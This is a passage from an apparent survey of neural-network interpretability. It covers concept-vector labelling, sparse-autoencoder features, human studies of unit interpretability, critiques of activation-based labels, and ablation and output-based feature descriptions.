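*Net2Vec* needs labelled examples of each concept. O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, start from a mixed unit instead:

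1. Find the 100 images that activate the unit most.
2. Group the images by how similar the activations of the whole layer are.
3. Remove outliers and any group with fewer than five images.
4. Average the layer's activations over each remaining group and scale the result to length 1. This gives one direction per group.

They applied this to a late layer of Inception V3 with 2,048 channels. Unit 35 responded to apples and to sports, and the method found a direction for each. The images furthest along one direction showed apples, and those furthest along the other showed sports.

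The number of directions the method finds depends on how different the user allows the images in a group to be. Unit 1 responded to underwater scenes, including some with scuba divers. With a strict limit, the method found separate directions for divers and for general underwater scenes, but with a looser limit it found only one. The user's choice of limit therefore partly determines whether this unit is said to have one meaning or two.

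Eight people, three of them experts, checked directions from the first eight units. They always spotted the image that came from a different direction, and they agreed with the proposed labels 97 per cent of the time. This shows that the groups are coherent. However, spotting one apple among sports pictures is easy, and the participants did not repeat the test with the original units.

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, 2025) reports that in networks like AlexNet, principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most, are significantly more interpretable than neurons. It also reports that these components strongly affect what the network does. Bau and colleagues used AlexNet in their rotation experiment, so its neurons can be more interpretable than random directions without being the most interpretable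 directions available.

### Sparse-autoencoder features as units

A sparse autoencoder looks for many directions at once. It takes a layer's activations $x$ and computes a longer list of feature activations $a$, from which it tries to reconstruct $x$:

$$a = \text{Act}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $W$ and the constants $b$ to make $\hat x$ close to $x$ while keeping most features at zero. The common ReLU version minimises $\|x-\hat x\|^2 + \lambda \|a\|_1$, where $\|a\|_1$ is the sum of the feature activations and a larger $\lambda$ leads to fewer active features. The Top-K version keeps only the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero.

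The three weighted sums in the superposition example have the form of such features. A sparse autoencoder with these three features would turn the two mixed units into separate features for dogs, cats and cars, and could reconstruct the original activations for any of the three. It could not tell the picture with both a dog and a cat from a picture of a car, because the layer's activations do not distinguish them.

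Unlike a neuron, a sparse-autoencoder feature depends on choices made after the network was trained, such as the number of features, the sparsity setting ($\lambda$ or $k$), and the data used to train the autoencoder. The feature is also not part of the network, so its effect on the output needs separate evidence.

### Tests with human participants

In 2023, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether larger models have clearer units. One reason to expect this is that a model with more units has less need for superposition. They tested 767 units from nine models, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. Some models had been trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

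Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that barely activated it. They then chose which of two new images activated the unit more. Guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time.

Participants were right about 80 per cent of the time for most models, and they did no better on any model than on GoogLeNet, the oldest. That figure reflects how well people understood a unit's strongest responses and overstates how well they understood its usual behaviour, because the two new images came from the extreme ends of the unit's range. When Zimmermann and colleagues used less extreme images for two of the models, accuracy dropped sharply, even though the more strongly activating image was still at the 99th percentile.

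Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that their study assumes concepts correspond to single units. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues tested this assumption with a similar task in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024, final version 2026). They analysed the answers of 392 participants on 80 neurons from a ResNet-50 and 80 from a VGG-16, and compared each neuron with a direction from a learned dictionary.

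Colin and colleagues built the dictionary with non-negative matrix factorisation rather than a sparse autoencoder. The factorisation approximates a table of activations as a sum of a few patterns with no negative entries. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most, learned ten patterns from the whole layer's activations on those images, and used the pattern that was most often the strongest.

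In the first experiment, participants could sometimes find the answer without understanding the unit. For example, if all the inactive images showed monkeys, participants could reject the new image with a monkey. The other two experiments therefore used inactive images from categories similar to those of the active ones.

| Network | Inactive images | Correct, neurons | Correct, dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
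| ResNet-50 | Any category | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Similar categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG-16 | Similar categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The dictionary did better in all three experiments. Colin and colleagues also estimated how strongly the class score depended on each neuron and each pattern. The patterns mattered about as much as the neurons in ResNet-50 and slightly more in VGG-16, so the networks do use the patterns that people found easier to recognise.

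The design favours the dictionary somewhat. If a neuron responds to apples and sports, the chosen pattern may cover only the apples, which makes its images more alike but leaves the sports unexplained. Colin and colleagues tested only one of the ten patterns for each neuron. They also write that their control for similar categories only partly worked.

The choice of unit also changed how the networks compared. ResNet-50 beat VGG-16 when participants saw dictionary patterns, but the two networks did not differ significantly when participants saw neurons. Colin and colleagues attribute this to greater superposition in ResNet-50, because its patterns were less aligned with single neurons. Its patterns scored 0.40, against 0.45 for VGG-16, on a scale where 1 means that a pattern uses only one neuron. In a layer with 256 channels, these scores correspond to patterns spread evenly over 100 and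 about 86 channels. The difference is small, and a pattern can be spread over many channels without superposition, as the dog and cat units were after the rotation.

These results weaken the conclusion that larger models are no easier to interpret, since Zimmermann and colleagues tested only single units. But newer models are not necessarily easier to interpret even with better units. In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) asked people to predict where sparse-autoencoder features of vision transformers would be active in a new image. People did consistently worse with self-supervised and foundation models, which learn from broad data for general use, than with models trained on labelled images.

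### What a layer has learned and what a unit means

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, separate two questions that these experiments tend to mix: whether a layer has learned a given concept, and what a given unit means. They treat a concept $C$ as the set of inputs that have it, and a unit $i$ as the set $N_i$ of inputs that activate it. Two functions connect the sets:

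$$f(C) = \{\,i : C \subseteq N_i\,\}, \qquad g(M) = \bigcap_{i \in M} N_i$$

The function $f$ takes a concept and returns every unit that is active on all of the concept's examples. The function $g$ takes a group of units $M$ and returns the inputs that activate all of them.

In the superposition example, suppose that every picture shows a single object. Both units are active on every car, so $f(\text{car})$ contains both. No other picture activates both, so $g$ returns exactly the cars, and the layer has learned the concept "car" even though neither unit means "car". If the set also included pictures of a dog and a cat together, $g$ would return those too. For dogs, $f$ returns only unit 1, and $g$ then returns dogs and cars. Subtracting unit 2 from unit 1 would isolate the dogs, but $g$ does not include subtraction. Whether a layer has learned a concept therefore also depends on which ways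 of combining units one accepts.

Network Dissection looks for concepts in individual units, so a low count of unique detectors does not show that concepts are missing from the layer. Rotating AlexNet's representation removed most of its detectors, even though the layer still held the same information.

Zhang and colleagues also work out when each kind of match is possible. On a finite set of inputs, a single ReLU feature can separate a concept from everything else only if a flat boundary can. A group of features can use several boundaries, so it can also separate a concept surrounded by others, provided that no outside example is a weighted average of the concept's own examples. In a test with artificial data, the best single feature for such a concept had an F1 of 0.41, and a group of seven had 0.89.

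Real data gave similar results for ReLU autoencoders. Of 15 concepts (ten classes of photographs and five review ratings), 13 matched a group of features better than any single feature. But when Zhang and colleagues also included Top-K autoencoders, a single Top-K feature was the best match for 12 of the 15. Whether a Top-K feature is active depends on how strongly it responds compared with the others, so a single feature can have a more complicated boundary. A clear label for such a feature does not mean that it works independently of the others.

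On this account, whether a unit is polysemantic depends on human vocabulary, because the set of inputs that activate it is itself a concept, even if it has no name. Unit 16 in the study by O'Mahony and colleagues responded to many kinds of elliptical objects. It has one meaning if the list of concepts includes "ellipse", but seems to have many if the list names only objects. But one could defend any unit this way, by calling whatever images activate it a concept. A new name is informative only if people can use it to predict the unit's response to images they have not seen, as they could with "ellipse" or "pet".

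Zhang and colleagues found a similar mismatch in Gemma-2-2B, a language model, using 36 sparse autoencoders. For each letter, they took the features active on at least 70 per cent of the word fragments starting with that letter, then chose the one active on the fewest fragments overall. The fragments that activated the chosen feature roughly matched those starting with the letter in only 5 per cent of cases. The feature for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", so someone who began with the feature should label it roughly "b near the start". But someone who began with the concept "starts with b" would find the same feature and might conclude that the model had learned that concept.

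## The objection that agreement ignores the network's internal structure

Replacing neurons with directions or sparse-autoencoder features changes which activations go into the agreement score, but the score still depends only on the unit's activations and a concept vector. Critics argue that a label based on these alone cannot show what role the unit plays in the network. Their argument is hard to dispute, but people disagree about which claims it refutes.

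### One label, two networks

As before, let $f(x)$ be a layer's activations on input $x$ and $g$ the rest of the network, so that the output is $g(f(x))$. The label of unit $k$ is the concept $t$ with the highest score $s(a_k, c_t)$, where $a_k$ lists the unit's activations on the $n$ probing inputs. This score depends on the network only through $a_k$. Unit $k$ would therefore keep its label and score if we replaced $g$, which is everything above the layer. It would also keep them if we replaced the layers below with others that gave it the same activations on the probing inputs.

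This is true of almost every evaluation that Oikarinen and colleagues examined. Soft WPMI, the score used in *CLIP-Dissect*, is a partial exception because it also depends on the activations of the other units in the layer. But it doesn't depend on how the network uses any of these activations.

Suppose two networks rate photographs of skin lesions for malignancy, and both contain the same two units. Unit 1 is active when a ruler lies next to the lesion, and unit 2 is active when the lesion has an irregular border. The first network outputs the activation of unit 1, $y = a_1$, and the second outputs the activation of unit 2, $y = a_2$.

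| Photograph | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | First network, $y = a_1$ | Second network, $y = a_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler, regular border | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| No ruler, irregular border | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ruler, irregular border | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No ruler, regular border | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In both networks, "ruler" has an IoU of 1 with unit 1, so unit 1 gets that label. Setting unit 1 to zero makes the first network rate every lesion as benign but does not change the second network's ratings. An auditor with only the labels would find a ruler detector in each network but could not tell which network uses it to rate lesions.

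A network's labels and its output can each change without the other. When Bau and colleagues rotated AlexNet's channels, for example, the labels changed but the output stayed the same.

Critics raise four objections that are easy to confuse: the network may not use the unit, a label omits the unit's relations to other units, the method does not show what produces the unit's response, and it imposes human words on features that may not match human concepts. The last objection does not follow from the invariance argument, because it concerns the choice of concept vectors and would apply even if the score took every weight in the network into account.

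### Units that the network may not use

Freiesleben objects that Network Dissection tests only whether a channel is active in the right places. He argues that a unit represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and has the concept's *functional role*. He illustrates this role with a child who can solve sums she has never seen because she has learned addition. Likewise, if part of a network represents addition, the network should be unable to add without that part.

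Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in their review of the field, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They want a description of a component to cover what causes it to activate, what happens afterwards, or preferably both. Inputs that strongly activate a component provide only correlational evidence, even about the causes. They add that a probe can be trained successfully on activations that have no causal connection to the output. David Bau, the first author of *Network Dissection*, is one of the review's 29 authors, although the review does not necessarily reflect each author's views.

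Barez and colleagues give the example of a neuron for "blue", which should be active on the word "blue" and close to zero otherwise. Changing its activation should also shift the model's output towards or away from blue-related concepts. They classify methods based on human concepts as typically correlational, but accept that such methods become mechanistic when researchers combine them with interventions.

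Language models provide evidence that the difference matters in practice. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. Amplifying it shifts the model's output towards war. This effect is consistent with the activating text, since the feature promotes "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", but a label based only on that text would leave out war.

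Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested descriptions of features from four language models in two ways. One test checked whether sentences written to fit the description activated the feature more than neutral sentences did. The other gave a language model three sets of text, one of which the studied model had generated while the feature was amplified, and asked it to pick the set that matched the description. Descriptions based on activating inputs usually did better on the first test, and descriptions based on the feature's effects did better on the second, often by a wide margin. Evidently, a description that accurately predicts when a feature is active can still be poor at predicting what the feature does. Combining both kinds of evidence generally gave the best results on both tests.

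One reply is that training makes the extreme case of an unused unit unlikely. If unit 1 affects the output $y$ through a single outgoing weight $v$, training adjusts each of its incoming weights $w_i$ in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\; v\; \frac{\partial a_1}{\partial w_i}$$

where $L$ is the training error. If $v$ is zero throughout training, this product is zero too, and the unit never learns to detect rulers or anything else. A sharply selective unit in a trained network has therefore probably been useful at some point.

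This reply gives some reason to expect that the unit matters, but it doesn't show how. The unit may have been useful early in training and later become redundant. Developers also often retrain a trained network for a new task, where some of the old units may be useless. Even if the unit still matters, its label is "ruler" whether a ruler raises the malignancy rating, as when $v$ is 4, or lowers it, as when $v$ is −4.

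Defenders of labelling can also reply that they never claimed to describe a unit's function. By Freiesleben's own account, Network Dissection aims to break a classifier into disentangled components with semantic meaning. Dreyer and colleagues describe it as an indirect measure of interpretability, based on how far neurons align with a large set of expected concepts. Neither description mentions the network's output. Oikarinen and colleagues treat a label only as a way to predict activations, and explicitly set aside explanations based on the output. If a label only has to predict activations, "ruler" is a perfect label for unit 1 in both networks.

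The reply works for researchers who claim no more than this, but some claim more. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* describes the goal as finding a concept for a neuron's "behavior and functionality", although its guarantees cover only agreement scores. Freiesleben warns that some methods already give end users explanations that assume units represent human concepts. A patient who learns that an "irregular border" unit was active will take this as a reason for the diagnosis.

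### Freiesleben's case against the numbers

Freiesleben also finds the results of Network Dissection unimpressive and considers both the scores and the cut-off too low. He writes that only a small fraction of the units in ResNet, the network with the most detectors, pass the cut-off, and that only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit. Up to 37 units match the single concept "airplane".

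Most of these points are weaker than his argument about function. Network Dissection's threshold keeps the IoU low even for good detectors, and the aeroplane unit in the 2020 study detected aeroplanes well despite its low score. "A small fraction" also seems too harsh, since Zhou, Bau and Torralba counted more than a third of the channels in the last convolutional layer of a scene-trained ResNet as object detectors.

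The 37 aeroplane units are a more serious problem. They could be near-copies of one another or respond to different parts of an aeroplane, and some could even suppress others. Freiesleben expects that removing all 37 would only slightly reduce the network's ability to recognise aeroplanes, but he infers this from experiments that removed other units. The shared "aeroplane" label does not help to decide whether he is right.

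### Relations between units

A concept is normally connected to other concepts. Someone who understands "aeroplane" knows that an aeroplane is a vehicle and has wings. Boge (2023), whose view Freiesleben reports, argues that neural networks develop "functional concept proxies" rather than concepts in this sense. A proxy can stand in for a concept when the network draws certain conclusions, but it does not capture the concept's meaning or its relations to other concepts. If Boge is right, labelling a unit "aeroplane" overstates what the network has learned.

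Freiesleben's example is a well-known picture of a panda that a classifier mistakes for a gibbon after someone adds noise too faint for people to notice. He argues that the panda's shape should override the texture, however strongly the network associates that texture with gibbons. The fault may lie in how the network weights its units relative to one another, which the units' labels do not show.

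Suppose that two networks each have one unit that responds to panda shapes, with activation $s$, and another that responds to gibbon textures, with activation $t$. The first network computes its gibbon score as $5t - s$ and the second as $t - 5s$. If the altered picture gives $s = 1$ and $t = 0.6$ in both, the first network's gibbon score is 2 and the second's is −4.4. Only the first network misclassifies the picture as a gibbon, although the units have the same correct labels in both networks.

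Researchers can add relations between units to the labels. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that automatic labelling could expand to cover a feature's effects and its relationships with other features. The activations of a layer's units already show which units tend to be active together, but units can be active together without being connected. In the panda example, the correlation between $s$ and $t$ is the same in both networks, and only the weights differ. The objection therefore shows that single labels are incomplete, but gives no reason to think they are wrong.

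### How the response comes about

Sharkey and colleagues also distinguish shallower descriptions of a component, which rely on correlations and connect it only to the input or the output, from deeper ones, which explain how it interacts with other components. One of their examples is a small transformer that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. People might solve such sums with simple carrying, but the network used a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as combinations of waves, and researchers worked this out only afterwards. An output unit for the answer 7 would match the concept "the answer is 7" perfectly, whichever procedure the network used.

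The usual reply is that a unit's activations already reflect its incoming weights, because the network computes them from those weights. This is true, and one can sometimes even work backwards. If a unit replaces negative totals with zero, every input with a positive activation gives an exact equation

$$a = w \cdot h + b$$

where $h$ lists the activations in the layer below, $w$ the incoming weights and $b$ a constant. A neuron above a layer of 4,096 neurons has 4,097 unknowns, so 4,097 active inputs are enough to find them all, provided that the equations are independent of one another.

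But labelling methods do not solve these equations. They reduce $a_k$ to a single score for each concept, and many different sets of weights lead to the same best concept. The probing images may also have too little variety to tell different computations apart. Freiesleben mentions a classifier that learned to distinguish huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. Suppose a unit receives one input that is active on wolf shapes and another that is active on snow:

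| Weight for wolf shape | Weight for snow | Wolf in snow | Wolf on grass | Snow, no wolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If every wolf in the probing dataset stands in snow and no other picture shows a wolf or snow, the three versions of the unit have identical activations. The label "wolf" then gets a perfect score for all three, even though the version with no weight on wolf shapes would not activate for a wolf on grass.

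This should worry even people who want labels only for predicting activations. However, the remedy need not involve weights, since a single photograph of a wolf on grass would distinguish the three versions. The reply about incoming weights is therefore strongest when the probing images are varied enough to show separately the concepts that usually occur together.

*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, 2026) shows how much else can differ between whole networks with similar activations. It examines scores that researchers use to compare two networks, or a network and a brain. One of them, representational similarity analysis (RSA), measures how similar one network's activations are for each pair of images, does the same for the other network, and compares the two sets of results. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) makes a similar comparison. The Procrustes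 score measures how well one network's activations fit the other's after a rotation.

Bertram and colleagues trained small convolutional networks to read handwritten digits. In some of them, an extra training objective pushed units that preferred the same digit to respond more alike. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5 per cent. They trained 20 ordinary networks and 20 with the extra objective, and measured how similar both kinds were to the ordinary ones.

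| Measure | Ordinary networks | Networks with the extra objective |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Tendency of units that prefer the same digit to connect, second convolutional layer | 0.277 | 0.501 |
| Accuracy on strongly blurred digits | 31.8% | 28.2% |

Similarity scores from RSA, CKA and Procrustes did not differ significantly between the two kinds of network, even though the networks' connections did. Accuracy on blurred digits also differed significantly, but the difference was small, and the connections differed much more.

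Bertram and colleagues used similarity scores that pool all the units in a layer, whereas a label describes a single unit. They did not test unit labels, so their result does not directly apply to them. Units in the altered networks responded more sharply to single digits, so a method that labelled each unit with a digit might well have found higher agreement in those networks. The experiment supports the claim that similar activations do not guarantee similar wiring, but it also suggests that examining single units can reveal differences that pooled scores hide.

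### Features that people have no word for

Freiesleben asks how a network might tell sweaters from shoes. It could use the shape that defines each object, or clues that people also use, such as pleats and shoelaces. It could also use a texture typical of sweaters that people don't rely on, or a background that happens to be common in the dataset. He concludes that networks probably learn a mixture of human and non-human concepts, and speculates that many more of the concepts useful for prediction are non-human than human.

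A unit that responds to the texture of sweaters would be active mostly on sweaters, so "sweater" might get a high score. The score would not show that the unit ignores sleeves and collars. Sharkey and colleagues have the same worry about looking for a theme in a component's top examples, because people may project familiar concepts onto a network that uses unfamiliar ones.

Norrenbrock and colleagues point out that a network may treat black and brown as entirely different and still encode both in one unit. A method based on language would find the two words similar and label the unit "dark", as if it had a single meaning. They therefore count the distinction as important to the network if separating black from brown improves its predictions, however similar the words are. They also point out that a feature could seem to have several meanings even if it had only one. With 1,000 classes, a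 feature in their type of classifier may serve about 100 of them on average, and no person could name one concept equally important to all 100.

These are good reasons to distrust labels, but they are not reasons to expect better names from internal structure. Weights can be interpreted in words only when some of the units are tied to recognisable inputs or outputs. For example, knowing that unit 9 receives a weight of 3 from unit 4 and −2 from unit 7 is not enough to determine whether unit 4 responds to wings or to wheels.

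Methods that start from weights have the same need. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes features of language models using the words that matter most for activating them and the words they promote or suppress in the output. A language model then turns these lists into a sentence, partly because the promoted words often include unrelated or random words. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) labels the features in diagrams of how features influence one another. Even though these diagrams are available, its default prompt tells the language model to treat activating text as the primary evidence for a label and to consider output words only when they show a clear, consistent pattern.

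The objection about human words therefore applies to any method that describes units in words, and it is a reason to leave some units unlabeled.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) distinguish the *vehicle* of a representation, the internal part that carries information, from its *content*, what the information is about. When researchers label a unit, they propose a content for a vehicle because the two tend to occur together. On Williams and colleagues' account, a feature requires such a correspondence, and the model must also use that correspondence in its task. They hold that internal structure, including the weights, explains something only once researchers have shown its effect on the system's behaviour.

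In the two skin-lesion networks, the units connect directly to the output, so their outgoing weights would show whether each network rates lesions by their rulers. In a deep network, a unit's outgoing weights show only its effect on the next layer, and later layers may cancel that effect. Replacing agreement scores with a table of weights would therefore not show whether a deep network rates lesions by their rulers.

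### Claims that the argument defeats

Even a perfect agreement score cannot show that a network classified a lesion as malignant because of the ruler, that removing the ruler unit would change the rating, or that two networks with the same labels work in the same way. More images, better raters and a better choice of score do not help, because none of them adds information about $g$.

The objection does not affect the claim that unit 1 is active on rulers in these photographs, which is equally true of both networks. With enough images, the claim also extends to new photographs from the same source. It may or may not hold for other kinds of photograph, but one can find out by showing the network some.

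Counts of how many concepts match at least one unit also remain valid as descriptions of a layer's activations. A higher count alone justifies calling a network more "interpretable" only if the word means that its units respond to things people can name, not that people can follow how the network reaches its decisions.

A label can still help an auditor decide which units to test first. An auditor who worries that rulers affect the ratings could not test the effect of switching off every combination of units, but the label "ruler" is a good reason to start with unit 1.

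## Measuring a unit by its connections and its effects

Researchers call switching off a unit *ablation*. Unlike an agreement score, the result of ablation depends on how the rest of the network uses the unit, so it can show whether the network needs the units with good labels.

### Switching a unit off

Researchers ablate a unit by fixing its activation at one value for every image and leaving the rest of the network unchanged. If the unit is a channel, they fix every position of its activation map at that value. They measure the network's performance on test images before and after the ablation, and take the loss in performance as the unit's importance.

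When a unit's activation is fixed to measure its effect, the usual value is zero, and the main alternative is the unit's average activation. If a unit has an activation of 10 on one image in ten and 0 on the rest, its average is 1. Fixing it at zero changes its output only on the images that activated it. Fixing it at 1 also changes its output on all the others, so the next layer receives a weak signal of the concept from every image. Zero is the worse choice for a unit whose activation is always between 9 and 11. The next layer never received a zero from this unit in training, so a large loss in performance may only reflect how unusual the value is.

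*On the importance of single directions for generalization* compared setting units to zero with setting them to their average activation in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. Setting them to zero did less damage, so Morcos and colleagues used zero throughout.

Other units can hide a unit's importance. Suppose two units detect aeroplanes and the next layer computes $\min(1, a_1 + a_2)$. When both are active, removing either one leaves the result at 1, so each seems unimportant, but if both are removed, the network can no longer detect aeroplanes. If the 37 aeroplane units in ResNet work like this, ablating them one at a time would show no effect.

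### Class-selective units and overall performance

Morcos and colleagues tested whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than others. They used a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. For each unit, they computed a selectivity index, which compares its average activation on the class that activates it most with its average on all other classes. They also measured how much the network's test loss rose when they removed the unit.

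In the digit network, a unit's selectivity and its importance had a rank correlation of only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so selective units tended to be less important. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units may be misleading.

Depth may explain part of the negative correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from ablating it. Selectivity rose with depth while the damage fell, which would produce a negative correlation across the whole network even if there were none within any layer. In a layer-by-layer analysis, early layers accounted for most of the correlation. Later layers, where Network Dissection finds most of its object detectors, showed no relationship.

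The study also measured selectivity for classes, not for concepts in general, as Morcos and colleagues point out. In a scene classifier, a lamp detector would be active on bedrooms, hotel rooms and living rooms, so it could have a low selectivity index even with a label that fits it very well.

### Losses in single classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), but measured the drop in accuracy for each class. They removed units from AlexNet and ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet or Places. Removing an AlexNet unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy on 365 kinds of scene from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfall scenes by 50 points.

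The two measures differ because overall accuracy is the average of the class accuracies when every class has the same number of test images. If removing a unit took one class from 100 per cent to zero, the average over 365 classes would fall by only 0.27 points. A unit whose removal lowered every class's accuracy by one point would seem almost four times as important, because the average would also fall by one point. Overall accuracy therefore favours units that help every class a little.

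This explains much of the disagreement between the two studies, but probably not all of it. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so losing one completely would lower overall accuracy by ten points, yet the negative correlation was strongest there.

For more than half the units in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, removing the unit lowers accuracy on at least one class by over ten points. Picking the worst-hit of 365 classes exaggerates the effect, since one class may do badly by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed random directions, by rotating the layer's activations, setting one coordinate to zero and rotating them back. The largest drops in class accuracy were smaller than when they removed single units, so individual units carry more class-specific information than random directions do.

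Removing units that agreed more closely with a concept, as measured by IoU, tended to cause smaller losses in overall accuracy but larger losses in the worst-hit class. The loss in the worst-hit class was less strongly related to IoU than to class selectivity, perhaps because a concept such as "bed" helps with several classes. The sum of the absolute values of a unit's weights, which doesn't depend on any concept, predicted both kinds of loss.

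Zhou and colleagues also tested whether labels can be used to predict which class a unit matters to most. They trained five copies of AlexNet from different starting weights. On three of them, they fitted a simple classifier that took a unit's IoU with each of 1,198 concepts and predicted which class would lose most from the unit's removal. On the other two networks, the classifier was right for 38.7 per cent of units, compared with 0.3 per cent for uniform guessing among 365 classes. Class selectivity predicted the class about as well, at 38.1 per cent.

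This is some of the best evidence that agreement scores contain information about function. The prediction relies on ablations in similar networks to learn, for example, that bed units matter for bedrooms. It was wrong for about three units in five, so a user would still have to test the unit.

### Removing groups of labelled units

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* removed several of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 at once. For each kind of scene, the study ranked units by how much their removal hurt the network's ability to tell that scene from all the others. It used training images to rank the units and new images to measure the effect of removing them.

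The four most important units for "ski resort" had labels for snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table shows how removing different groups of units affected the network. Guessing would give 50 per cent in the middle column and 0.27 per cent in the last.

| Units removed | Ski resorts against other scenes | All 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
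| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The same held for other scenes. Removing a scene's 20 most important units reduced accuracy on that scene to 53.0 per cent on average, while removing the other 492 instead lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points. Units that were among the four most important for many scenes also tended to have higher IoUs than units that were important for one scene or none.

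These units were chosen by their effect, and their labels turned out to make sense. Choosing units by label and then predicting their effect gives stronger support for the labels, and the study did this with image generators. In a GAN that draws churches, it removed the 20 units with the highest IoU for trees. Over 10,000 pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3 per cent. Buildings stayed as they were, and the network drew the walls and windows that the trees had hidden. Nearly half the tree area remained, so other units must also help to draw trees.

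The study also forced 20 door units to high activations at chosen positions. This readily added doors to buildings, especially where there was already a window, but almost never to trees or the sky. "Door" is a good label for these units, but their effect depends on the rest of the picture. The labels and the measured areas came from the same segmentation model, so a systematic error in how it identifies doors could affect both.

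### What ablation cannot settle

Removing several units together may have a different effect than single removals suggest. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that Amjad and colleagues (2018), like Morcos and colleagues, found selective units no more important than other units when removed one at a time. When Amjad and colleagues removed many units together, selectivity seemed mildly beneficial.

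Ablation also tests a network that developed with the unit in place. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) argues that it therefore cannot show whether the network would have done just as well without ever learning such units. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos changed the training objective to encourage or discourage class selectivity. According to *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), their follow-up work found that increasing selectivity made networks more robust to deliberately misleading changes to an image, while reducing it made them more robust to natural disturbances. The 2023 paper also finds that selectivity matters for learning early in training.

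### Descriptions from the words a feature promotes

Ablation measures the size of a unit's effect but does not describe the effect. A language model outputs scores for words and word fragments, called tokens, so the tokens whose scores a unit changes can be used to label it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues developed two methods that do this.

VocabProj needs no text at all. It takes the direction $v_f$ that the feature adds to the model's internal state and applies the model's last step to it:

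$$w = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(v_f)$$

Here LayerNorm rescales the direction, and the matrix $W_U$ turns the final state into a score for each token. The largest entries of $w$ belong to the tokens the feature promotes most, and the smallest to those it suppresses. GPT-4o mini receives the top and bottom 50 tokens and writes a description of the feature.

TokenChange runs the model on 32 random passages, runs it again with the feature fixed at a high activation, and averages the change in each token's score. GPT-4o mini then describes the 20 tokens with the highest average change and the 20 with the lowest. Because TokenChange intervenes on the running model, it includes the effects of later layers. VocabProj skips those layers, which probably explains why it does worse on features in early layers.

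In the test that matches descriptions to text generated with the feature amplified, guessing would be right a third of the time. For sparse-autoencoder features of Gemma-2, the match was right for 49.2 per cent of descriptions based on activating text, 56.5 per cent of those from VocabProj and 54.9 per cent of those from TokenChange. But for neurons of Llama-3.1 Instruct, descriptions based on activating text did better on the test of activations, with 85.6 per cent passing, compared with 71.2 per cent for VocabProj and 74 per cent for TokenChange.

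Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features. The descriptions were similar for 41 features. For 23, the output description was more general, and for another 23, the two described different aspects that made sense together. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation. The sample included only descriptions that had passed both tests, so disagreement may be more common among features in general.

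Output descriptions also helped to find inputs that activate "dead" features, which had not been active on any text in a large collection. Prompts built from the descriptions and tokens activated 62 per cent of the dead features in one part of Gemma-2 and 9.1 per cent in another. Each feature got 1,600 prompts, so some of the success may be due to the number of attempts. Still, many of these features were inactive only because the collection lacked the right text.

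VocabProj does not measure which inputs activate a feature, while an agreement score does not measure the feature's effects. Replacing all the layers below the feature would change the inputs that activate it but leave VocabProj's description the same. Both methods also work poorly for features that no token expresses, such as a word's position in the text.

### Effects that pass through later layers

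Neurons in CLIP's image network are harder to study by their effects. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) explain in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* that a neuron contributes almost nothing directly to the output, and that removing it reveals little because other neurons compensate. They therefore measure the neuron's effect on the output through the attention heads of later layers.

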